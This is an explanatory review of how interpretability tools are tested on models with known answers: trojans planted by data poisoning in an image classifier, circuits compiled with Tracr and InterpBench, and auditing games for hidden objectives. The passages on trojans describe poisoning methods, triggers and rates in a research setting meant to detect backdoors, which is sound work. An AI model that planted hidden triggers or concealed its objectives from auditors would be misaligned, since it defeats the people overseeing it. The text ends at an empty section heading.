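# Testing interpretability tools on models with planted trojans, circuits and objectives

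## Why test interpretability tools on models whose answer is known?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, that turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The operations depend on numerical weights, often billions of them. Developers set these weights through a training process rather than by hand, adjusting them gradually until the network produces good outputs on example data. As a result, nobody has written down how the finished network works. An interpretability tool is any method that produces information about how such a network turns inputs into outputs.

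Feature attribution tools, also called saliency tools, score each part of an input by its influence on the output. For a picture labelled "dog", they produce a heat map over the pixels. Feature synthesis tools construct new inputs that produce a chosen behaviour, such as an image that activates a single neuron (one unit of the network) as strongly as possible. Other tools work on activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes while processing an input.

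The most popular tool for activations in recent years is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rests on the hypothesis that a network stores far more concepts than its layers have dimensions, each as a direction in the space of activations, with only a few in use at once. An SAE is a second network. It converts an activation vector x into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training minimises

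‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "legal terminology".

People have to interpret the output of these tools, and they can get it wrong. Someone who sees a heat map concentrated on a dog's ears will conclude that the network recognises dogs by their ears. That may be true, but checking it requires ground truth, which is a correct answer known independently of the tool being tested. Without ground truth, a convincing but wrong explanation can look exactly like a correct one.

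### Casper's case for useful tasks

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, began a twelve-part series of posts about this weakness. The first post, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (Casper, 2023), starts from the limits of test sets. A model can score well on held-out examples and still have biases or deceptive habits that the examples do not reveal, so the people who oversee it need ways to find problems they did not think to test for. Interpretability tools were meant to do this, but engineers rarely used them, even though one dataset already listed 5,199 papers on the subject. Casper wrote the series to explain this gap and to turn the field towards methods that help people debug real systems.

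Casper put most of the blame on evaluation. Many researchers judged an explanation by whether it looked right to them, and some had proposed "persuadability" as a formal criterion. Casper objected that this treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. If researchers get credit for satisfying explanations, they will also develop methods suited to mechanisms simple enough to grasp at a glance, and publish their best-looking examples. This improves the methods' best-case performance, but anyone checking a dangerous system depends on their average or worst-case performance.

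A measurement can be objective and test a falsifiable claim but still be irrelevant to anything an engineer wants to do. Casper gave some of his own earlier work on clustering neurons as an example. A common variant of this problem is grading a tool by the quantity it was built to optimise. Each team also devised its own test, so it could pick one that favoured its method.

Casper illustrated the standard he wanted with a neuron in an image classifier. Suppose feature synthesis produces a picture for this neuron that looks like dogs. This only suggests a hypothesis, that the neuron detects dogs. The evidence is stronger if the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, but a neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. Now suppose a researcher deletes the neuron and the network stops recognising dogs, including dogs unlike those in its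 training data, while everything else works as before. In Casper's view, only then has the interpretation proved useful, because someone has used it to predict and control what the network does.

To find out how often published work met such a standard, Casper searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, and found four papers with "interpretability" in the title.

- A study of how individual training images influence an image-generating model checked, among other things, that images count as influential for themselves, which Casper called trivial.
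- A paper on a logical language for querying models measured only running time, on decision trees.
- A method for speeding up image models came with heat maps that its authors called "obviously" better than the alternatives; Casper did not find it obvious.
- A training method for cleaner saliency maps had quantitative scores, but its authors compared it with a random baseline and did not connect the scores to a practical use.

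Four papers are a small sample, and Casper graded them alone. But a search rule determined which papers he graded, so he could not have chosen weak ones to suit his argument. He also claimed only that none of them would persuade an engineer, not that they were bad.

He accepted three kinds of task as proof that a tool is useful. A tool can help people predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, for example by discovering a trojan, an implanted link between a specific input feature and a wrong output. It can guide edits that change the model's behaviour as intended. Or it can let people replace the network with a simpler program reverse-engineered from it.

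Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned whether interpretability tools need to be useful now. Replying to Casper's opening post, he pointed out that a line of research may lack working tools because parts of a sound plan do not exist yet, which is no cause for alarm. Other commenters gave the example that researchers can hardly trace a language model's computations until they understand how networks pack many concepts into few dimensions. This is a fair reason not to require that a tool be useful today, but its makers still need to show that its results are true, and the evidence on that has become less favourable since 2023.

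### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of the time. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. When thousands of locations are tested, some will pass by luck unless the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons, and the neuroscientists had deliberately left that correction out.

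In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran an equivalent experiment on BERT, a language model from Google. They set its weights at random, so that it had learned nothing, then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and searched the activations for signs of whether each review was favourable. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with the sentiment labels. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, also predicted the labels with some success. This is possible because a random network still passes along information about which words went in, and the probe can learn from the labels which words go with praise. But a researcher who didn't know that the weights were random could have reported that BERT represents sentiment.

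Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and count how often a copy does as well as the original. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies and 1,000 sentences, every layer of the properly trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. The test is coarse, since a single copy that matches the original raises p to 2/21, or about 0.10, and the trained network's advantage did grow in its later layers. Probes for parts of speech still passed the test in the middle layers, and probes for the geographical location of place names passed in the final layers of another language model, Pythia-160m. So trained networks do contain learned structure, but the usual comparison with guessing is too weak to separate it from what random networks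 also have.

SAEs have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, some intact and some with randomised weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The scores for intact and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, though a gap remained in small models. But features from the randomised models tended to respond to one word or word fragment, while those from the intact models became less tied to single words in the later layers. A description such as "active on the word *river*" can therefore be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned.

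Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the tool instead of the model. They froze parts of the SAE at random values, or kept them close to random, and compared these versions with fully trained SAEs. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. The second result is also a problem for Casper, because guiding edits is one of the tasks he accepted as proof.

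Méloux and colleagues attribute such results to the fact that several incompatible explanations often fit the same observations equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish and picks the masculine article *el*, and a particular neuron causes the choice. In the training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might detect men, which would not. Both explanations make the same predictions on data like these. Only a sentence that separates the two concepts could decide between them, and a researcher has to suspect the ambiguity before looking for such a sentence.

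### Causal scrubbing, and the replies to the sceptics

One reader objected to Casper that a rigorous test of explanations already existed. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation by changing the things that should not matter if the explanation is right. Suppose the explanation is that a small network answers "true" when the first or second of three numbers exceeds 3, and that component A checks the first number. Then A should carry the same information whether the first number is 5 or 8, and an experimenter should be able to copy its activation from one run into the other without hurting performance. Components that are irrelevant under the explanation can take their values from any input. The procedure makes as many swaps at once as are consistent with the explanation and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

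The method can expose incomplete explanations. The Redwood team applied it to induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this preserved only 35% of the performance. After the researchers let information travel along several more paths, the figure rose to 86%. One of the researchers later said that the work's core contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that it had convinced the team to leave the field.

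Casper called causal scrubbing a highly valuable way to measure how well a hypothesis seems to explain a network, but he noted pitfalls. Someone has to supply the hypothesis, and for a large model that is the hard part, comparable to writing a program that reproduces what the model does. He also warned that part of a network may perform a task in isolation without performing it inside the network. Other researchers had obtained working subnetworks from random weights just by deleting the connections that hurt performance. Redwood Research acknowledged that the procedure also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Causal scrubbing therefore tests a hypothesis someone already has, but doesn't show whether a given tool would have led anyone to the right explanation.

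Christopher Potts of Stanford offered a broader defence of the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which lists cases to rebut the charge that interpretability has led to no improvements. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that was then the best available, and the discovery of induction in language models later led to better designs for a rival type of network. Potts also counts informal study of how networks behave as interpretability, a broad definition that weakens his claim. He conceded that there was no success story on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it through further training and new standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals played a part. Potts's cases would satisfy Casper's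 demand for usefulness, but building a more accurate classifier is a different job from catching a hidden fault, and as of August 2025 he had no example of the latter.

By then, researchers in the field had made much of Casper's complaint part of their own agenda. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors including Casper, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that mistaking hypotheses for conclusions is regrettably common, and that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones. They list several ways to check an explanation, from predicting activations on new inputs to building a replacement part by hand. The highest standard on their list is to beat rival methods at a real task that wasn't chosen to favour the tool, and they report that tools tested this way had not proved consistently useful. They also recommend benchmarks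 built on networks whose workings are known in advance, but warn that too much attention to toy models could favour methods that fail in realistic settings.

### The logic of a planted property

In these benchmarks, experimenters put a property of their choosing into a model, give the model to people or programs that have the tool but have not been given the answer, and count how often the property is found. Casper and colleagues did this with trojans in an image classifier. A compiler called Tracr writes a known program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In auditing games, teams search a language model for an objective that its trainers taught it to hide.

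Finding a planted property is evidence that the tool conveys something true about the model, provided that two comparisons hold. Investigators without the tool must do worse, or the tool has added nothing. The tool must not report the same property in a model that lacks it, or the finding is spurious. A failure is also more informative than it would be on an ordinary network, where there may be nothing to find. When a property has been planted, a failure means that the tool or its user missed it.

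Korznikov and colleagues ran a simple experiment of this kind, using artificial activations instead of a model. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, mixed about 20 of them into each activation, and gave four types of SAE the correct number of features in advance. When all features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the data. Researchers would normally consider that figure fairly good, so they would have missed the failure if they hadn't known the true features. The team then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real networks. The best type's recovery rate fell from 99.9% to 43%, and the other three types recovered between 7% and 9% of the features.

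That fall is the reason for caution about natural flaws, which arise in training without anyone intending them. Only the frequencies of the features had changed, and a planted flaw can differ from a natural one in many more respects. It may be easier to find, because a short burst of extra training can leave a concentrated trace, and because experimenters tend to plant flaws they can describe in a sentence, whereas a natural flaw may have no short description. It may also be harder to find, if experimenters choose an arbitrary trigger or train the model to conceal the flaw. If a tool misses an easy planted flaw, there is little reason to trust it with a subtle natural one, but finding a planted flaw shows only that the tool works on flaws of that kind.

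## Can the tools help people find a flaw planted in an image classifier?

After Casper called for useful tests, he, Li and colleagues (2023) ran one in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and measured how well various tools helped people find them. The network sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

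The team planted the trojans by data poisoning, which means altering a small part of the training data so that the network learns a false association. For each trojan they picked a wrong output at random, altered some images or labels to match, and trained the network for two more passes through the data. They used three kinds of trigger, with four trojans of each kind:

- **Patch:** a small picture pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji made the network answer "bullfrog". The team pasted each patch into 1 in 3,000 training images, at random positions and with blurred edges, so that the network could not simply learn to react to a sharp border.
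- **Style:** a photograph redrawn in the texture of another picture. A piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans became a "ruler". The team restyled 1 in 3,000 images for each trojan.
- **Natural feature:** an object that already appears in the photograph. A fork made the network answer "cicada". Here the team changed only the labels, on about 1 in 1,500 images that a separate detector had picked out.

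The patches worked on 92% to 98% of the images used to check them, the styles on 82% to 100%, and the natural features on only 31% to 43%. Half of the patch and style trojans worked only in one category of image. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an "orangutan". To teach the network to respond to the star only on wallets, the team also added the star to images of other things without changing their labels.

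After the poisoning, the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. An engineer might notice the drop, but test photographs without a smiley emoji would not reveal that the network links smileys to "bullfrog". The natural-feature trojans are less well hidden. If forks appear in test photographs at the same rate as the team relabelled them in training, a set of 50,000 would contain about 33, and the network would misclassify about ten of those as cicadas. Someone who looked through the photographs wrongly labelled "cicada" could spot the forks without any interpretability tool.

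### Highlighting a trigger that is in the picture

Casper and colleagues first tested feature attribution tools on images that already contained the trigger, which an engineer looking for an unknown bug would not have. They ran 16 tools from a public software library on 100 photographs with patches. They scored each tool's heat maps by their correlation with a map that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Their baseline was an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a picture and ignores the network.

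Only one tool, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes. Five other tools did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. Occlusion's success may be specific to patches of this size, because it is known to struggle with very small features, large ones and sets of features.

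This way of scoring may be too harsh. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes and mouth, a heat map of just the eyes and mouth is correct but covers only part of the patch. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, added a test that avoids the problem. They take the pixels that a tool ranks highest and restore them to their state before the trigger was added:

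x̂ = x̃ ⊙ (1 − S) + x ⊙ S

Here x̃ is the image with the trigger, x is the original, S is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. If the tool has found the pixels that matter, the network should return to its correct answer on the repaired image x̂. Yang and colleagues compared nine tools this way, but they left out occlusion and similar methods, which they considered unreliable and slow, so their benchmark doesn't test the tool that performed best in 2023.

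### Reconstructing a trigger that nobody has seen

An engineer who has no picture of the trigger can still use feature synthesis, which needs only the network and a suspicious output. Casper and colleagues compared nine synthesis tools, seven from earlier work and two of their own. For each wrong category that a trigger produced, they used each tool to generate 100 images and kept the ten that best met the tool's own objective.

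TABOR, a method from computer security, searches for a patch that makes the network put images in the target category, with penalties that keep the patch small and simple. Feature visualization adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The team tested four versions of it. Each used either the category's output neuron or neurons in the layer before it, and built the image either from waves (a Fourier representation) or with a small network that turns positions into colours. They also tested adversarial patches, patterns optimised pixel by pixel to fool the network wherever they are pasted.

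Robust feature-level adversaries, which Casper and other colleagues invented earlier, are also patches, but an image generator makes them. The method adjusts the generator's internal activations instead of individual pixels, so the patches consist of shapes and textures that the generator can draw. One of the two new tools retrains the generator itself, which can then produce any number of patches. The other, SNAFUE, finds real pictures that have the same effect. It makes synthetic patches, searches 265,457 pictures for the 300 that produce the most similar activations in the network, and leaves out pictures that the network already associates with the target category. It then pastes the 300 into other photographs and keeps the ten that raise the target category's probability most.

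The researchers recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Each of nine groups saw the images from one tool, and the tenth group saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose which of eight options the images reminded them of, so random guesses would be correct 12.5% of the time.

With the best tool, people found the right answer 49% of the time. The strongest tools were the two generator-based ones, SNAFUE, and the version of feature visualization that used the output neuron and the small colour network. TABOR and both Fourier versions of feature visualization had no convincing success. Pictures of inner neurons helped less than pictures of the output neuron, although the team had picked the inner neurons with the largest effect on the target category. No tool was generally successful with the style trojans. The people who saw all the images did best overall, since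 the tools failed on different trojans, but 12 trojans are too few to establish a small lead.

Surveys are expensive, so the team also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well pictures and captions match. CLIP did worse than people did and was less consistent. For most tools, it judged each of the ten pictures separately and the team averaged its confidence, whereas people could look for what the ten had in common. The two scores are also not quite comparable. A confidence of 30% in the right option may still be the highest of the eight, and a person with the same leaning would have answered correctly.

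### How much the trojan results can show

Casper and colleagues concede that they used few trojans and that the results may depend on the survey's design. They also concede that poisoning tends to create strong links, which may make trojans much easier to find than real bugs. The multiple-choice format helped too, because someone who would never have thought of a fork can pick it from a list. Telling the tools which category to investigate also helped.

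However, the strength of the link does not explain which trojans people found. The style triggers worked almost every time but were the hardest to identify. People identified forks and apples with several tools, even though those triggers worked less than half the time. A more likely explanation is that a style has no outline and affects the whole picture, so patches show it poorly, and survey participants may not recognise it even in a good reconstruction.

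The paper also reports flaws that nobody had planted. The team ran SNAFUE on a smaller classifier, ResNet18, for 5,000 pairs of categories that the network tended to confuse, and kept the most effective picture for each pair. When pasted into other images, 963 of these 5,000 pictures fooled the network at least half the time. Between unrelated categories, such as clothing and traffic objects, only one picture in 1,000 did so. Pasting in a picture of a cat, for example, made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and pictures of young children made it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. A tool that did well on trojans can therefore also find natural flaws of a similar kind, but the share it finds is unknown because nobody has a complete list of them.

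### The competition of 2024

In September 2023 the team opened the benchmark to other researchers in a competition attached to SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. One task was to beat the 49% success rate on the original 12 trojans. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of the tool that retrains an image generator.

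The other task was closer to real debugging. The organisers planted four more natural-feature trojans and kept them secret. Entrants received the network and the four wrong categories and had to name the triggers without a list of options. The triggers worked only 18% to 40% of the time, but two of the five teams named all four.

| Entry | Lawn mower (trigger: spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
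|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen, using SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

Boxing gloves are an understandable guess, because any network trained on ordinary photographs is likely to associate them with punching bags. A tool can therefore reveal a real association other than the planted one. Tagade and Rumbelow reported that, with their method too, the normal features of a category tended to obscure the trojan.

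The methods of both winning teams include a way round this: a comparison with a clean network. Angus Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, starts from a word such as "carrot". CLIP turns the word into a vector t, and a learned linear map h converts t into a direction in the classifier's activation space. The sensitivity of a category to the word is then

S = g · h(t)

where g is the gradient, which describes how the category's score changes as the activations change. Nicolson ranked words by how much S differed between the trojaned network and an ordinary ImageNet network, although an expert can also filter the words by hand. Yun's team compared the two networks' predictions to select their patches. Such comparisons cancel out whatever both networks have learned. They are less useful against natural flaws, since ordinary training produces those flaws and the reference network may well share them.

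Casper, Yun and colleagues concluded that tools could now help people find all the patch and natural-feature trojans, but that the style trojans were still hard to find.

### Later work on planted flaws in image models

In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) planted a flaw that, unlike a trojan, could easily arise by accident. They trained a network to diagnose chest X-rays after removing every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Every remaining patient with a collapsed lung had a device, so the network could learn to look for devices instead. Of the 50 sentences to which the network's collapsed-lung diagnosis was most sensitive, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data.

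The experiment also shows that a test set can conceal a flaw when it shares the bias of the training data. AUROC measures how well a method ranks true cases above false ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 is chance. The biased network's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.68 on ordinary test images but 0.81 on images with the same bias as the training data. The standard network also produced 13 sentences that mention devices, so without it for comparison, a user could not easily tell how many mentions indicate a problem.

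Security researchers have continued to work on reconstructing triggers. *DISTIL* (2025) uses an image generator guided by the suspect classifier, and addresses the risk that the reconstructed pattern fools the network but isn't the planted trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies planted backdoors in a newer type of image model. The researchers used their knowledge of the trigger to find a direction in the activations that represents it, then used that direction to remove the backdoor. This tests whether an explanation can be used to repair the model, but not whether a tool would have found an unknown trigger.

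### Casper's challenge for mechanists

People can find a trigger without explaining how the network processes it. In February 2023 Casper set a separate challenge for researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. He trained two small networks on labels produced by secret rules and asked readers to recover the rules. He complained that such researchers usually chose problems they expected to solve, whereas his challenge gave them no choice.

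Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn spent about 24 working hours on each of the two problems. The first network sorted handwritten digits into two classes. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), they report that feature visualization produced pictures of a "1" for some neurons and of its photographic negative for others. The network put images that closely resembled either picture in one class and all other images in the second. When they suppressed the 48 neurons that detected the "1", accuracy fell to chance on images similar to the "1" but hardly changed on images similar to the negative. When they tested this explanation with causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's swapping test, 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

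Casper confirmed the rule and called the result a clear win. But he had published the picture of the "1" as a hint, and he says in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that one person used it to find the rule by playing with the model, without examining its internals.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. The secret rule added and subtracted points under conditions involving squares, square roots and a remainder. On a grid of all number pairs, the rule's outputs formed irregular bars and curved regions. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had largely memorised these shapes. It computed two scores from the pair of numbers and output 1 when both passed a threshold. This account held up under causal scrubbing at about 94% accuracy, but it included no part of the original formula. The researchers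 argued that nobody could feasibly recover the formula from the network.

Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He took it as evidence that networks may often interpolate between examples instead of learning a compact program, which would limit what reverse engineering can teach people about the world. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider this a loss, because they had set out to understand the network and mostly had. Their position is stronger if the aim is to test interpretability tools. Casper knew the rule behind the training labels, but that rule was not the ground truth about how the network worked, so failing to recover it does not count against an otherwise accurate explanation.

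## Can the tools recover a circuit that is known in advance?

The network in Casper's challenge got its weights from training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) instead presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The components and connections that carry out the program are the transformer's circuit, so a researcher can compare the circuit a tool proposes with the real one.

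### From a program to a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Its layers read these vectors and add their results to them, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information between tokens using "heads", each of which computes a weighted average of information from certain tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately.

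Tracr's programs are in RASP, a language whose operations match these layers. An elementwise operation changes each value on its own, as an MLP does. A "select" operation chooses which tokens each position looks at, and an "aggregate" operation averages a value over them. Together, the two do the work of an attention head. The following program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

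```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", it works like this:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens selected | x | x, a | x, a, c | x, a, c, x |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first converts the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, then arranges these in layers so that each result is computed before another operation uses it. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the shared memory. Finally, Tracr writes out the weights.

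The compiled transformer for this program has four layers. The first MLP computes is_x, and the attention head after it computes the average. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing, and are there only because attention and MLP layers must alternate. A tool that reports that either of them matters is wrong.

Ordinary training would hardly ever produce such a network. Most of its weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, whereas trained networks seem to pack many concepts into few dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled models more realistic by training a matrix to compress the shared memory into fewer dimensions. The fraction program then needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program still sorted numbers almost perfectly, but its layers produced different activations from the original's. It apparently stored each number's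 target position as a quantity in one dimension, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. The compiled program was therefore no longer an exact ground truth for the compressed network. Lindner and colleagues advise researchers to treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a tool.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a new transformer and penalise it whenever its internal workings differ from those of a compiled one. This gives more natural weights, and the circuit is still known.

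The method relies on interchange interventions, the kind of swap that causal scrubbing uses. In a run on a base input b, an experimenter replaces the activation of one component V with its value from a source input s. Write M(b, s, V) for the output of model M after this replacement. If H is the known circuit and N is the network in training, the first part of the loss is

Σ Loss( H(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V)) )

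where Π(V) is the part of N that is supposed to play the role of V, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. The loss is low when the same replacement has the same effect on both models.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate a gap in this loss with a circuit that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the network adds up its nodes, and the circuit node computes 3x, the second node x + 1 and the third 1 − x. The total is always 3x + 2. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, replacing the circuit node's activation gives 12 + 2 + 0 = 14, which is the correct output for 4. But the other two nodes also depend on x, so replacing the second node's activation instead changes the output from 5 to 8, although this node should not affect the output. The first loss does not test for this because it covers only replacements in the circuit.

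Gupta and colleagues therefore added a "strictness" loss:

Σ Loss( y, N(b, s, U) )

U is a component outside the circuit, and y is the correct output for the base input. Replacing U's activation must leave the answer unchanged, so the second and third nodes can contribute only constants. A third loss trains the model to answer correctly when there is no intervention.

The team built 86 models this way. In 85 of them, the circuit came from a Tracr program. The last used a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, a task known as indirect object identification. The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr-based models. Components outside the circuit often affected the output when the team trained without the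 strictness loss, but had little effect when the loss was included. The models' weights also resembled those of ordinary networks much more closely than Tracr's did.

However, the ground truth depends partly on the type of intervention. When the team set activations to zero instead of taking them from another input, some components outside the circuit did affect the output. They acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, although many in the field consider this test unreliable.

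### Which methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested several methods that search for circuits automatically. Most of them score edges, the connections along which one component's output reaches another:

- **ACDC** replaces the activation on one edge at a time and removes the edge if the output hardly changes.
- **Subnetwork probing** trains a mask that switches off components, with a penalty for each one it keeps. An edgewise version masks edges instead.
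- **Edge attribution patching** estimates the effect of replacing an edge's activation without doing it. It multiplies the change in activation by the output's gradient.
- **Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients** averages the gradient over several points between the two activations, because the gradient at a single point can mislead.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others. ACDC clearly beat ordinary subnetwork probing, with a randomly chosen ACDC score exceeding a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two methods. ACDC was statistically tied with attribution patching with integrated gradients. Edgewise subnetwork probing was a close third, and plain attribution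 patching did poorly.

How the models were trained may have affected this ranking. The team trained them until they passed every intervention test on the validation data, and found that the models' gradients had become very small. This could make subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching work less well, since both depend on gradients, though integrated gradients seemed unaffected. A method that fails here might therefore do better on an ordinary language model.

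The newest study is *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* by Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026). Other methods start afresh with each model, but this team trained a graph neural network, which operates on nodes and connections, on many transformers and their correct circuits. They had to add eight models to InterpBench to have enough examples. On 16 models kept out of training, the network's median AUROC was 0.946. A second method, which fits a small network to each transformer without using the correct circuits, reached 0.950, so learning from known circuits brought no clear advantage. All the models were trained with the same recipe, so the graph network may have partly learned what circuits look like under that recipe, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such models.

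### MIB and circuits in real language models

According to Tan and colleagues, there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) combines InterpBench with language models trained in the usual way, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Only the InterpBench part has a planted circuit. For the other models, MIB measures whether a proposed circuit behaves like the whole model.

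Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe its two tracks. The first is about finding circuits for tasks such as indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. To test a circuit C, the evaluators replace the activations outside it with those from a different input and calculate its faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

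Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer over the one that is correct for the other input. N is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, for which the evaluators replace everything. If m is 0 for the empty circuit, 4 for the full model and 3 for the proposed circuit, then f is 0.75.

Larger circuits usually preserve more of the behaviour, so MIB calculates f for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and measures two areas on the resulting curve. The area under the curve, called CPR, is higher for circuits that make the model perform well. The area between the curve and 1, called CMD, measures how far the circuits depart from the full model, and 0 is best. A circuit that leaves out components that hurt the model's performance can have an f of 1.5, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD. CMD is better for explaining a model's mistakes, because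 the circuit then needs to include those components.

A method can have a high CPR without finding the circuit the model uses. Exact edge patching replaces the activation on each edge in turn and measures the effect, which attribution patching only estimates. On GPT-2's name task, exact edge patching had a CPR of 2.30, the highest among the methods MIB started with. The edges it chose therefore produce good answers, but the full model may rely mainly on other edges.

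Methods can also rank differently on planted circuits than on natural ones. Arad and colleagues list two versions of plain attribution patching. One replaces activations with those from a different input, as the evaluators do, and the other replaces them with averages. On GPT-2's name task, the first did better, with a CMD of 0.03 against 0.29. On InterpBench, the second did slightly better, with 0.78 against 0.73, compared with 0.44 for random scores.

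Methods that score edges separately can also miss how the edges work together. Tan and colleagues show that when two edges feed into the same component, changing both can have an effect beyond the sum of the separate effects. For small changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, the extra effect is approximately

Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂

where Q describes how the gradient itself changes with the component's input. Scores for single edges leave this term out.

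In 2025, three teams entered new circuit-finding methods in a competition based on MIB. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and raised the best CPR on GPT-2's name task to 2.43. Another resampled the data and discarded edges that helped in some samples but hurt in others. This lowered CMD to 0.02 on GPT-2's name task, but did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions with Llama (0.45 against 0.09). No team submitted results for the InterpBench column, so it is unknown whether the new methods are better at finding a true circuit. Faithfulness scores alone cannot show this, because they depend on how the evaluators replace activations. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents software for comparing such methods, replacing activations differently can reverse the methods' ranking.

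### Finding a variable inside the activations

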